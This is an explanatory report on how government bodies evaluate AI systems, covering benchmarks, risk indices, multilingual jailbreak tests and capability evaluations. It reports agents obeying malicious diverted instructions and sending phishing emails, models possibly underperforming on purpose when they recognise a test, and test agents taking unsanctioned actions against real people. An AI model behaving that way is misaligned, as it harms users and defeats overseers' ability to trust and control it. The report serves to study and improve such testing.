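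Suppose the editor of a small magazine in Taipei asks: "A ministry wants me to take down an article that criticises it. Do I have to, and is criticising the government really our job?" The tester gives one point for knowing that Taiwan's constitution protects freedom of publication. The second point is for explaining that a request is not necessarily a binding order and that the editor should ask for its legal basis. The third is for agreeing that the press should hold the government to account. Three models might score as follows:

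| Model | Recalls the constitutional protection | Applies it to the request | Agrees about the role of the press | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | 67% |

The editor would probably do best with model A because its legal help is complete. A ministry worried about mainland propaganda would reject that model first. Someone trying to improve model C would add legal text to its training data, but this would do little for model B, which already contains that legal knowledge.

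Testers could use separate questions to distinguish a model that doesn't know the law from one that can't apply it. They can ask directly what the constitution protects, then describe several requests, some binding and some not. A model that gets the first question right and the others wrong has trouble applying what it knows. Questions about values also need to be separated, into those about fact and those about opinion. "What do most people in Taiwan expect of the press?" has an answer that a survey can check, while "What should the press do?" calls for an opinion. If a model answers the first correctly but declines to answer the second, a tester should not score this as ignorance of Taiwan.

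### Questions about British public services

CitizenQuery-UK concentrates on facts, with 22,066 questions and answers about benefits, taxes, immigration and other public services. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation, collaborated on it with a data science office at NASA, the American space agency. Shinde worked on it during a fellowship at the ODI, and the NASA office provided staff, interns and much of the computing power. The ODI's account does not name a separate funder or indicate that the British government commissioned the benchmark, although the researchers hope it will lead to a government testing programme.

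The researchers downloaded 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the UK government's main website. Qwen 2.5 72B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote nine questions and answers for each page. The researchers gave it imaginary users who differed in age, income, education and region, and had it imitate how people ask for advice on forums such as Reddit. They published three sets of questions and kept a fourth private. Using a language model made it practical to cover 139 subjects, but any mistake it made in reading a page could end up in the answer key.

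Three people checked the same sample of 100 pairs twice, and the researchers used feedback to revise their instructions to the model. Even if 3% of all the answers (about 660) were wrong, a random sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of containing no wrong answers. The answer key also goes out of date when the government changes a rule.

The researchers scored answers with an adapted version of FActScore, a method that breaks a text into separate claims and checks each against a reference. If an answer contains ten claims and gov.uk supports eight, it scores 80%. This works well for facts such as the deadline for a tax return. But a claim can be true even if gov.uk doesn't support it, such as a useful tip from a charity that the government's page omits. The score therefore measures agreement with the official source, which in this field is usually, but not always, the same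 as being correct.

The eleven models were generally accurate, and some small ones did about as well as larger, more expensive ones. The researchers were more worried by the variation between answers. A chatbot that makes ten claims in each of 100 answers and gets nine right every time has the same 90% average as one that gives 90 perfect answers and ten that are wrong throughout, but only the second completely misinforms ten people. The researchers found a "long tail" of bad answers in every model. Many of the models were small or cheap, so newer and stronger ones probably make fewer mistakes.

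The examples in the ODI's announcement involve different abilities. GPT-OSS-20B got the eligibility rules for Guardian's Allowance wrong, which looks like a failure of recall. Qwen3-32B, responding to a pregnant woman, incorrectly described the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland. That error may reflect a failure to recall the rule or a failure to apply it. Qwen3-32B also gave a small charity the standard deadline for a tax return. The response should have been a question about the charity's legal form, because the deadline depends on it.

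The models seldom responded that they didn't know. The ODI argues that no advice is better than bad advice on such matters, and that developers may not want their products to seem ignorant. The benchmark can only partly test whether a model detects when it can't answer, because the researchers built each question from a page that contains the answer. They also adjusted their instructions so that the expected answers would not refer people elsewhere unnecessarily. A response of "I don't know" therefore avoids an error but never matches the expected answer. To test for this ability, researchers would have to add questions that gov.uk can't answer, or questions like the charity's, which lack a necessary detail.

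The models also wrote too much. When the researchers showed them examples of good answers, they wrote less, but a larger share of what they wrote lacked support on gov.uk. A public agency that asks a chatbot to be brief would therefore have to test the shorter answers too, because they may leave out official information as well as padding.

### One test in ten languages

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have tried to run the same test in several languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual exercise in February 2025 and one on AI agents in July 2025. The multilingual exercise concerned safety rather than local facts, and looked at whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to *Improving international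 testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The English test had 699 prompts: 251 attempts to get around a model's safeguards (jailbreaking), 148 about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some of these prompts were harmless requests. People and translation software produced more than 6,000 prompts in the other languages, which native speakers checked. Some languages got only part of the set.

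Singapore's institute ran the models in all ten languages. A third model then judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People from the participating institutes also judged the responses, and their verdict counted where they disagreed with the third model.

The human markers accepted a slightly smaller share of responses in other languages than in English, although the results generally stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. The gap was not confined to languages with little training text, since it also appeared in Mandarin and Japanese. Both models were weakest against jailbreaking and strongest on intellectual property. The markers also noticed differences that an acceptability rate would hide:

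| Behaviour | Languages in which markers noticed it |
|---|---|
| Mixing another language into the answer | All except English and French |
| Giving a warning, then some harmful instructions anyway | Including Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu |
| More invented content or gibberish | Including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu |
| Avoiding a direct refusal | Including Farsi, French, Japanese and Korean |

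Vij and colleagues attribute the indirect refusals to politeness in those cultures. A judge looking for a plain "no" may miss them. It can also make the opposite mistake, giving too much weight to a warning and marking an answer as a refusal even though instructions follow. The exercise found the model judge promising for a first assessment but still in need of human checking, especially for subtle harms.

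Small differences between languages are weak evidence about the models. If a model gives acceptable responses to 80 of 100 prompts about violent crime, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. The institutes ran the test once in each language, after repeated trial runs in English and Japanese had looked consistent. Different people marked different languages, usually with little cross-checking, and some changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. Stricter markers could make the models look less safe in one language. The institutes could estimate this effect by having bilingual markers score the same sample in two languages.

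Translation may also have affected the results. Some prompts kept English names within sentences in another language, and others mentioned Japanese media figures whom a Kenyan user might not know. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. But a Kenyan version that names a local celebrity and a local crime may be easier or harder than the Japanese one, which would make the two scores less comparable.

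In the exercise on AI agents, the institutes still translated English material into eight other languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes several changes they made after the multilingual exercise. They used two model judges instead of one, asked human markers to record more about the quality of the output, and translated the judges' instructions into the language of the task to see whether that changed the judges' reasoning.

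## How is risk tested in a particular use?

The ten-language exercise counted how often two models gave acceptable responses. Such a count is not enough to determine how much harm a product built on one of those models would do, because the likelihood and severity of harm depend on where and how people use the model.

Before a chatbot's mistake can hurt somebody, a user has to ask the question, the model has to get it wrong, the application has to let the answer through, and the user has to act on it. The likelihood of harm in a conversation is therefore a product:

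P(harm) = P(question) × P(wrong answer) × P(answer gets through) × P(user acts on it)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A test of the model alone estimates only the second factor, and it doesn't measure severity at all. The American and Singaporean programmes below test applications, as TRACK-LLM is meant to.

### Three ways to test a meal planner

NIST launched ARIA in spring 2024 to observe what happens when people use AI applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each was a chatbot for one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a person's diet, and planning a trip.

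The tasks are harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. A spoiler represents information that an application must withhold, such as personal data or dangerous instructions. The meal planner represents risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and the travel planner represents confident false statements.

NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, which covered the whole application despite its name, a script entered fixed prompts. The script for the travel planner entered a question about the best public transport from Gaithersburg, Maryland, to Baltimore's harbour, then one about how the answer would change if one traveller used a wheelchair. In red teaming, testers tried to make the application fail, for instance by getting the travel planner to describe a drive from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used the application for an ordinary task, such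 as planning a meal they might like, and chatted for as long as they wanted. They then filled in a questionnaire, which included a question about how likely they were to cook the meal.

That last question bears on whether users would act on a mistake, which no script can measure. But because NIST assigned the tasks, the pilot couldn't show how often people would ask for such a meal in everyday life. NIST's *ARIA Design Document* states that the programme aims to understand how, when and for whom risks materialise. Meeting that aim would take far more people than the pilot had, and NIST planned the pilot to be much smaller than the first full evaluation.

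According to NIST (2025), seven annotators read 508 conversations and answered questions about them, including whether the application had violated a guardrail by releasing prohibited content or withholding permitted content. Counting both is sensible because a meal planner could avoid recommending peanuts to someone with an allergy simply by refusing every request. Of the 630 annotations with a clear yes or no, 185 (29%) recorded a violation. In another 111, the annotator could not tell. NIST also reports a smaller set of "calibrated" annotations, of which 49 of 267 (18%) recorded a violation. Calibration usually means that annotators first compare their judgements on shared examples, which could explain the lower percentage, but the two sets may also cover different conversations. Both sets include red-teaming conversations, so neither percentage measures how often violations occur in ordinary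 use.

### How the index works

NIST combines the results in the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx, which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning higher risk. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation and uses it to score three applications, based on 196 conversations and the opinions of 19 field testers and 51 red teamers.

The software converts every annotation and questionnaire answer to the 0–10 scale. On the seven-point question about helpfulness, for example, a 6 becomes 1.67 and a 4 becomes 5. It then summarises the answers to each question and combines these summaries into one score for annotators and one for users. The average of the two is the score for that kind of test. The scripted test has no users, so its score comes only from annotators. The overall score is the highest of the three test scores.

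| Score | Travel planner | TV chatbot | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts: annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming: annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming: users | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Red teaming: average | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing: annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing: users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing: average | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
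| Overall: highest of the three tests | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Using the highest score prevents a good result in one test from hiding a bad one in another, but it also means a few conversations can determine the total. The meal planner's score of 6.30 comes from a script of eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs; averaging the three tests would give 4.16. Its field testers were fairly happy with it. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems the annotators saw, or that the script doesn't resemble real use.

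The TV chatbot's score of 4.29 is stranger, because the typical field tester strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, which gives a risk of 0 on that question. But the user score is the median of five questions, and it was 5.00 because users gave the chatbot middling marks for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. Annotators did find some guardrail violations in field testing, but much of the 4.29 reflects that people didn't find the chatbot very useful, and a reader who saw only that number would probably think that it gave away plots.

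The index also doesn't account for severity. In the meal planner's field test, annotators scored it 7.42 for superfluous information and 2.50 for guardrail violations. Both scores count equally in their average, even though an undeclared nut can kill someone and padding in a recipe is only a nuisance. NIST intends to explore weights, and GovCIO Media reports that later rounds will let agencies fit the scores to their own tolerance for risk. Because the index's components are published, anyone can find these oddities and recalculate the total.

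NIST warns against comparing the three applications because they did different tasks and the scores have no margins of uncertainty. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* also rules out using ARIA for oversight or certification. NIST has since produced a manual for planning such evaluations, and in August 2026 it asked for comments on another method, TEVV-Athlon. According to UMBC (2026), TEVV-Athlon helps organisations design tests around the risks and aims of their own systems.

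### Singapore's pilot and Starter Kit

Singapore started with products that companies were already introducing. In the Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, AI Verify Foundation and IMDA paired 17 organisations that deploy language-model applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications came from sectors including health care and finance. IMDA then drew on the pilot and comments from more than 60 companies for the Starter Kit it published in January 2026.

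Much of the advice is about choosing a metric that fits the use. IMDA gives the example of hiring, where a company may care most about finding every suitable candidate (high recall) or about avoiding unsuitable ones (high precision). Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable. One program shortlists 150 people, 90 of them suitable, so its recall is 90% and its precision 60%. Another shortlists 60 people, 57 of them suitable, so its recall is 57% and its precision 95%. Which program is better depends on whether the company would rather interview 60 unsuitable people or miss 43 suitable ones.

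Suitable test data is often hard to get. A company's own records may be incomplete or badly organised, and public benchmarks may not resemble what its customers type. IMDA advises involving subject experts and covering inexperienced and malicious users as well as typical ones. It also suggests using software to generate more examples from a small set of real ones. This saves a lot of work, but the generated examples may well have the same gaps as the real ones.

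IMDA compares fixed rules with model judges for marking answers. Rules are cheap to run and always give the same verdict on the same answer, but they miss correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. A model judge can handle free text, but it may change its verdict between runs, score longer answers higher, or have the weakness the tester is looking for. Training a judge for one narrow task makes it more consistent but less useful for other tasks. Like the International Network, IMDA wants people to check a sample of the verdicts.

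The Starter Kit covers five risks:

| Risk | Recommended tests of the application's output |
|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Ask about the application's own field, and about topics outside it, where it should not invent an answer |
| Bias in decisions | Compare outcomes between groups; change one detail about a person and see whether the decision changes |
| Undesirable content | Measure how often and how easily it appears; check that the application still helps with harmless requests |
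| Data leakage | Do the same for sensitive information |
| Adversarial prompts | Try to override the instructions directly, or through text hidden in material the application reads |

IMDA also recommends testing the application's individual parts, such as its filters and document search. One way is to switch a part off and compare the results. These tests can find faults even when the answers look right. For example, a chatbot may retrieve an irrelevant document but still answer correctly from what the model learned in training. It may then fail on a later question that its training didn't cover.

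Companies can run some of the tests with Project Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's open-source toolkit, which pairs sets of questions with suitable judges. For a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, the foundation chose the judge that missed the fewest unacceptable responses. Benchmarks on Singapore's law and general facts were still in development when the Starter Kit came out.

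IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These numbers are enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If a chatbot passes all n prompts in a random sample, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is 6% for 50 prompts and 1.5% for 200. The Starter Kit wrongly estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. With that many, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%, and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000.

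Under the Starter Kit, an application reaches "baseline safety and reliability" when it meets the thresholds set by its own company. IMDA sets no common pass mark because a medical diagnosis tool has to be more accurate than a chatbot for general enquiries. Two companies selling similar medical tools could therefore set thresholds of 90% and 99% and both report reaching the baseline. A hospital choosing between them would need to see the thresholds and the test questions.

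### Voting advice in the Netherlands

A regulator can also test a use that a product's developer never intended. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 29, 2025, the country's data protection authority examined the advice chatbots give people who ask how to vote. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok with 1,500 fictitious voter profiles and compared the chatbots' advice with the results of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established websites that match a voter's opinions with the parties' positions.

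Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025) reports that either the hard-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA came first in over 56% of the chatbots' advice. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. DutchNews.nl (2025) puts the PVV at 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA at 25%.

How serious this is depends on the profiles. If the authority had divided the profiles equally among 15 parties, these two should have come first in about 13% of cases. If more of the imaginary voters agreed with the two parties, a higher share would have been correct. The comparison with the voting websites is therefore better evidence than the percentage alone. But StemWijzer and Kieskompas can give the same person different advice, and a tester should know how often they do before counting every difference from them as an error.

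The test measured the quality of the advice, but the risk also depends on how many people ask for it. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports a survey in which 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 8.4% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% of older people. It is harder to find out how many would follow the advice. The direction of the errors matters too. If the errors were random, many would cancel out in the national result, but errors that favour the same two parties add up, and a seat in the Dutch parliament takes only about 70,000 votes.

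The authority warned voters not to rely on chatbots. One of its officials, van der Burgt, told Euronews (2025) that chatbots should decline to give voting advice, as they already do when people ask how to make improvised weapons. Such a rule would be much easier to test than the quality of the advice, because testers would only have to count refusals and check that the chatbot still explained how to register or where to vote.

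Despite the warning, new websites that used language models to recommend local parties appeared before the municipal elections of March 2026. According to press reports, they recommended parties that weren't standing. Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a post on a company blog, says that the authority ran a second study and found that general chatbots often ignored local parties. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, Interior Minister Heerma replied that such tools remained unreliable even with very strict instructions. The minister had begun talks with chatbot companies, partly because of the authority's report.

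But no Dutch body had the power to act against an AI voting aid for being unreliable. The government had always stayed out of voting aids to remain neutral in elections, and Heerma was investigating whether that should change. The EU's AI Act treats systems used to influence how people vote as high-risk, and the Netherlands was still drafting the law it needed to enforce the act. The operator of keus.nl, one of the websites, took it offline voluntarily. The authority's test was good enough to support a public warning, but there was no legal decision for it to inform.

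### A benefits chatbot from start to finish

A government department that runs its own chatbot has more control, because it can change the product or decide not to launch it. The British cross-government testing framework gives departments a procedure for testing AI they buy or build. A department that buys a chatbot may be unable to inspect its parts, so it would do well to secure access for testing before signing the contract.

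Suppose a department wants to put a chatbot on its benefits website and expects 100,000 conversations a year. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Staff and welfare advisers begin by listing what could go wrong. A person might fill in the wrong form and have to start again. Someone who qualifies for a benefit might give up on claiming it because the chatbot says they don't qualify. A claimant might miss an appeal deadline. The chatbot might also reveal another person's records, but the department can prevent that by not giving it access to them.

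The staff then write test questions based on real letters and calls, and take the answers from the current rules. They also run a field trial to see how many users would act on a wrong answer without checking it. Wrong answers are rare, so the researchers plant some in the trial and correct them afterwards. Finally, the department gives each harm a severity weight. Having to redo a form counts as 1, losing a benefit as 10 and missing an appeal as 30.

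| Harm | Share of conversations where it could happen | Wrong answers in the test | Users who act on them | Harmful cases a year | Severity weight | Risk points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong form | 40% | 10 of 200 (5%) | 60% | 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Lost benefit | 30% | 8 of 400 (2%) | 50% | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Missed appeal | 5% | 8 of 200 (4%) | 75% | 150 | 30 | 4,500 |

Lost benefits come to 100,000 × 0.30 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 300 cases, and 300 × 10 = 3,000 points. The three harms total 8,700 points.

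The department measured the error rates and the share of users who act on a mistake. It estimated the number and mix of conversations from past calls, but a chatbot may attract different people with different questions. It chose the severity weights. If each missed appeal counted as 10 instead of 30, missed appeals would contribute 1,500 points, and lost benefits would become the biggest problem. Evidence about how much money people lose, or how often tribunals accept late appeals, could make the weights more reasonable. But no test of the chatbot can show that a missed appeal is three times as bad as a lost benefit.

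To reduce the risk, the department has the chatbot pass questions about appeals to staff. In a new test, the chatbot recognises 180 of the 200 appeal questions and answers the other 20 itself. If it is wrong on those as often as before, missed appeals fall from 150 to 15 a year (450 points). This adds about 4,500 calls a year. The department also puts a link to an official benefits calculator beside every answer about eligibility. In a second field trial, 30% of users act on a wrong answer without checking, down from 50%, so lost benefits fall to 180 cases (1,800 points). The risk from wrong forms is unchanged, so the residual risk (what remains after the safeguards) is 3,450 points.

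If the department had set its limit at 4,000, the chatbot would pass, but its true total could still be above the limit. It made 8 errors in 400 eligibility questions, so its true error rate on them could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 4%. That uncertainty alone means the total could be between about 2,550 and 5,250 points. Asking 1,600 eligibility questions instead of 400 would roughly halve the uncertainty.

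The limit is also a choice, and a better one might be based on the service people use now. The department could put the same questions to its telephone staff, who also make mistakes, and count the callers who give up while waiting. If the telephone service came to 6,000 points, the chatbot would probably be an improvement even at 5,250. If it came to 2,000, the chatbot would make things worse despite passing.

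A low total can also hide who bears the risk. An error rate of 2% could mean that the chatbot is wrong 1% of the time for nine-tenths of users and 11% for the rest, perhaps those who write in poor English. The department would have to test these groups separately to find such a gap. If it found one, it would have to decide whether to launch a service that works much less well for people who may need the benefits most.

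## What do state institutes learn about severe risks?

Public testers assess severe risks, such as biological attacks, through capability evaluations, often using a harmless task that needs the same skills as the dangerous one. A benefits department can run a field trial to see how many people act on a chatbot's mistake, but nobody can run a field trial of a biological attack, and governments want to know what a model can do before a real attack happens.

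The best-known testers of this kind are in Britain and the United States. The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives the centre's newest name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the centre released the results below as CAISI.

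### How the institutes test

Britain's AI Security Institute looks for abilities in models that could help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack or break into computer systems. It also tests whether models can complete long tasks with little human oversight, whether they can manipulate people's beliefs, and how well the models' safeguards hold. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes its methods.

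The cheapest test is a set of automated questions, for instance on how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. Experts write a marking guide, and a model judge applies it after the institute has compared the judge's marks with those of human experts. For cyberattacks, the institute often uses a game called "capture the flag", in which testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer and give the model tools for running programs by itself. The model succeeds if it returns the flag, so the scoring needs no judgement. In expert red teaming, specialists use the model, either working through the steps of a particular crime or starting from a broad goal such as making a lot of money. The slowest method is an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

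Testers usually have little time before a release, so the institute arranged these methods in tiers. A worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the next.

| Tier | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Prompts and tools tailored to the model, new ways around its safeguards, some work by experts | One to two weeks |
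| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes an uplift study | Several weeks |

Outside evaluators had a week to test Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is barely enough for the light tier. If the quick tests miss a capability, evaluators will never run the slower tests for it. The institute called the tiers a work in progress and said it did not know how well results in one tier predict results in another.

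A score on a set of virology questions means little without a comparison. The institute compares models with each other and with people, who may be experts or novices depending on the kind of attacker it is considering. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio risks and broken guardrails* describes an early test in which an Anthropic model matched and sometimes exceeded human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. The model had access to specialised biology software, so the result applies to the model together with those tools. The result also concerns work done at a computer. A trained biologist might gain a lot from such an analysis, but a novice might not know how to use it in a laboratory.

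### Successes and failures

If an agent captures the flag in a cybersecurity exercise, it can break into at least that system with those tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound on what a model can do. If the model solves 60% of a set of cybersecurity problems, testers can predict that it would solve about 60% of other problems from the same source. They can't make the same prediction for a hospital's network, because the designer of a capture-the-flag exercise makes sure there is a way in, and usually nobody is watching the exercise for intruders.

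Even a success needs checking, because the model may have been trained on a published solution, or the testers may have refined their prompts on the same tasks they later scored. The institute avoids the second problem by developing its prompts on one set of tasks and testing on another.

A failure is much weaker evidence, because it means only that these testers did not bring the capability out with the time and tools they had. They might have succeeded with a different prompt, further training on similar tasks, or software that lets the model search the web and check its own work. The institute wrote in 2024 that it was a long way from eliciting the best performance a determined attacker could get. It had also found that performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is not very reassuring about the others. A model might also recognise the test and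 do badly on purpose.

Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model breaks into a test system in 5% of runs. A benchmark that allows one run per task will usually record a failure. But an attacker who can try sixty times has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of getting in at least once, if the runs are independent and nobody notices the failed ones. The number of attempts a test should allow therefore depends on how many a real attacker could make before the defenders reacted.

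### How far behind is DeepSeek?

CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, show how much a finding can depend on the choice of tests. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could run the models itself, on cloud-based chips, without the company's consent. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and compared it with American models, including these two:

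| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| PortBench (non-public) | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
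| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The overall score comes from item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of different difficulty. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

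pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving the five fields equal weight. On its ability scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

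CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with models that were only two months old. Both could be accurate. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to its list before seeing any results. On the mathematics tests, all three models in the table score above 90%, which leaves little room for differences. The widest gaps are on the cyber benchmark and the two benchmarks whose tasks are not public. The scores alone can't show whether DeepSeek trained on public test questions or its model is simply worse at unfamiliar puzzles and long jobs with tools.

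The formula also assumes that a single ability determines performance on every kind of task. DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but scores 14 points lower on the cyber benchmark. A government worried about hacking should care far more about the cyber result than about the average, but the cyber result is one of the less certain numbers in the table. CAISI ran the model on only some of the 285 challenges and used the formula to estimate the rest. It also limited how many tokens the model could use on each challenge, and a larger allowance might have raised the score. CAISI did reproduce DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests that it had set the model up properly.

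The AI Security Institute looked only at cyber skills and found a smaller gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a closed model can do something alarming in January, people may be able to download a model with similar skills between May and August. Defenders would have roughly four to seven months to prepare, though the gap could shrink again.

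### Testing the safeguards

A model may be able to help with a crime but refuse to. Testers study the refusals separately from the ability, because a safeguard can fail even when the developer believes it works.

CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or handed over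 passwords.

The 8% comes from one technique, so a determined attacker who tries others might exceed it. Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* reports on a much broader exercise, in which the British institute tested 22 anonymised models with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards. Every model proved vulnerable, and the attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. For an attacker who can keep trying, the vulnerability of every model matters more than the failure of most attempts. It would be useful to know how much time and skill each break took, since a safeguard that stops amateurs prevents some harm even if experts can get around it.

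Refusals offer less protection in open-weight models like DeepSeek's, because users can remove them with further training. The difference between 94% and 8% is therefore most relevant to a company choosing a model for its own chatbot. It is less useful to a government concerned about technically skilled attackers, who could remove the safeguards from either country's open models.

The evaluation also had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as evidence that "American AI dominates". One test counted how often models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. A tester with such instructions has a reason to prefer tests on which Chinese models do badly, even if its numbers are correct. In 2026, CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't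 choose them after seeing the scores, but it could still have chosen tests that it expected to favour American models.

### From a capability to a harm

A dangerous capability leads to harm only if somebody wants to use it, gets past the safeguards, has everything else the attack requires, and overcomes the defences. The British institute calls the study of these steps risk modelling, and argues that without it testers can't translate evaluation results into assessments of risk. Some of the information this requires is about particular attackers and is highly sensitive, which is one reason for a state body to do this work.

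Uplift studies provide partial evidence about severe risks by measuring how much a model helps people with a related task. Suppose testers recruit 80 people with no scientific training and give them a harmless planning task that needs some of the same skills as a biological attack. Eight of the 40 people with only internet search succeed, compared with 14 of the 40 who also have the model. The model seems to have raised the success rate from 20% to 35%, although chance could explain the difference in groups this small.

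A bigger study would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but not the other uncertainties. Volunteers may try less hard than terrorists, and the harmless task may be easier than the dangerous one. Someone with a good plan still has to obtain materials and carry out the laboratory work. The same gain would matter much more if a hundred groups were attempting the attack than if none were. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced CAISSI's November 2026 request for public comments on draft practices for evaluating uplift.

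The danger from cyberattacks depends heavily on the defenders, who can use the same models as attackers to find and fix flaws. A hospital that installs fixes within a day faces less danger from a capable model than one that takes six months, even though the model's score on a cyber benchmark is the same in both cases.

Reports of real attacks provide another kind of evidence. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined. Liam Byrne, an MP who questioned him, published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The increase suggests that attackers are now using these capabilities widely. But the count also depends on how carefully victims look for signs of AI, and it does not measure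 how many of the attacks would have failed without AI.

### When a test causes harm

To learn what an attacker could do, testers may give an agent the tools an attacker would have, including internet access. In August 2026, the British institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agents used models from Anthropic and OpenAI and also attacked organisations. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) puts the number of unsanctioned actions at 19.

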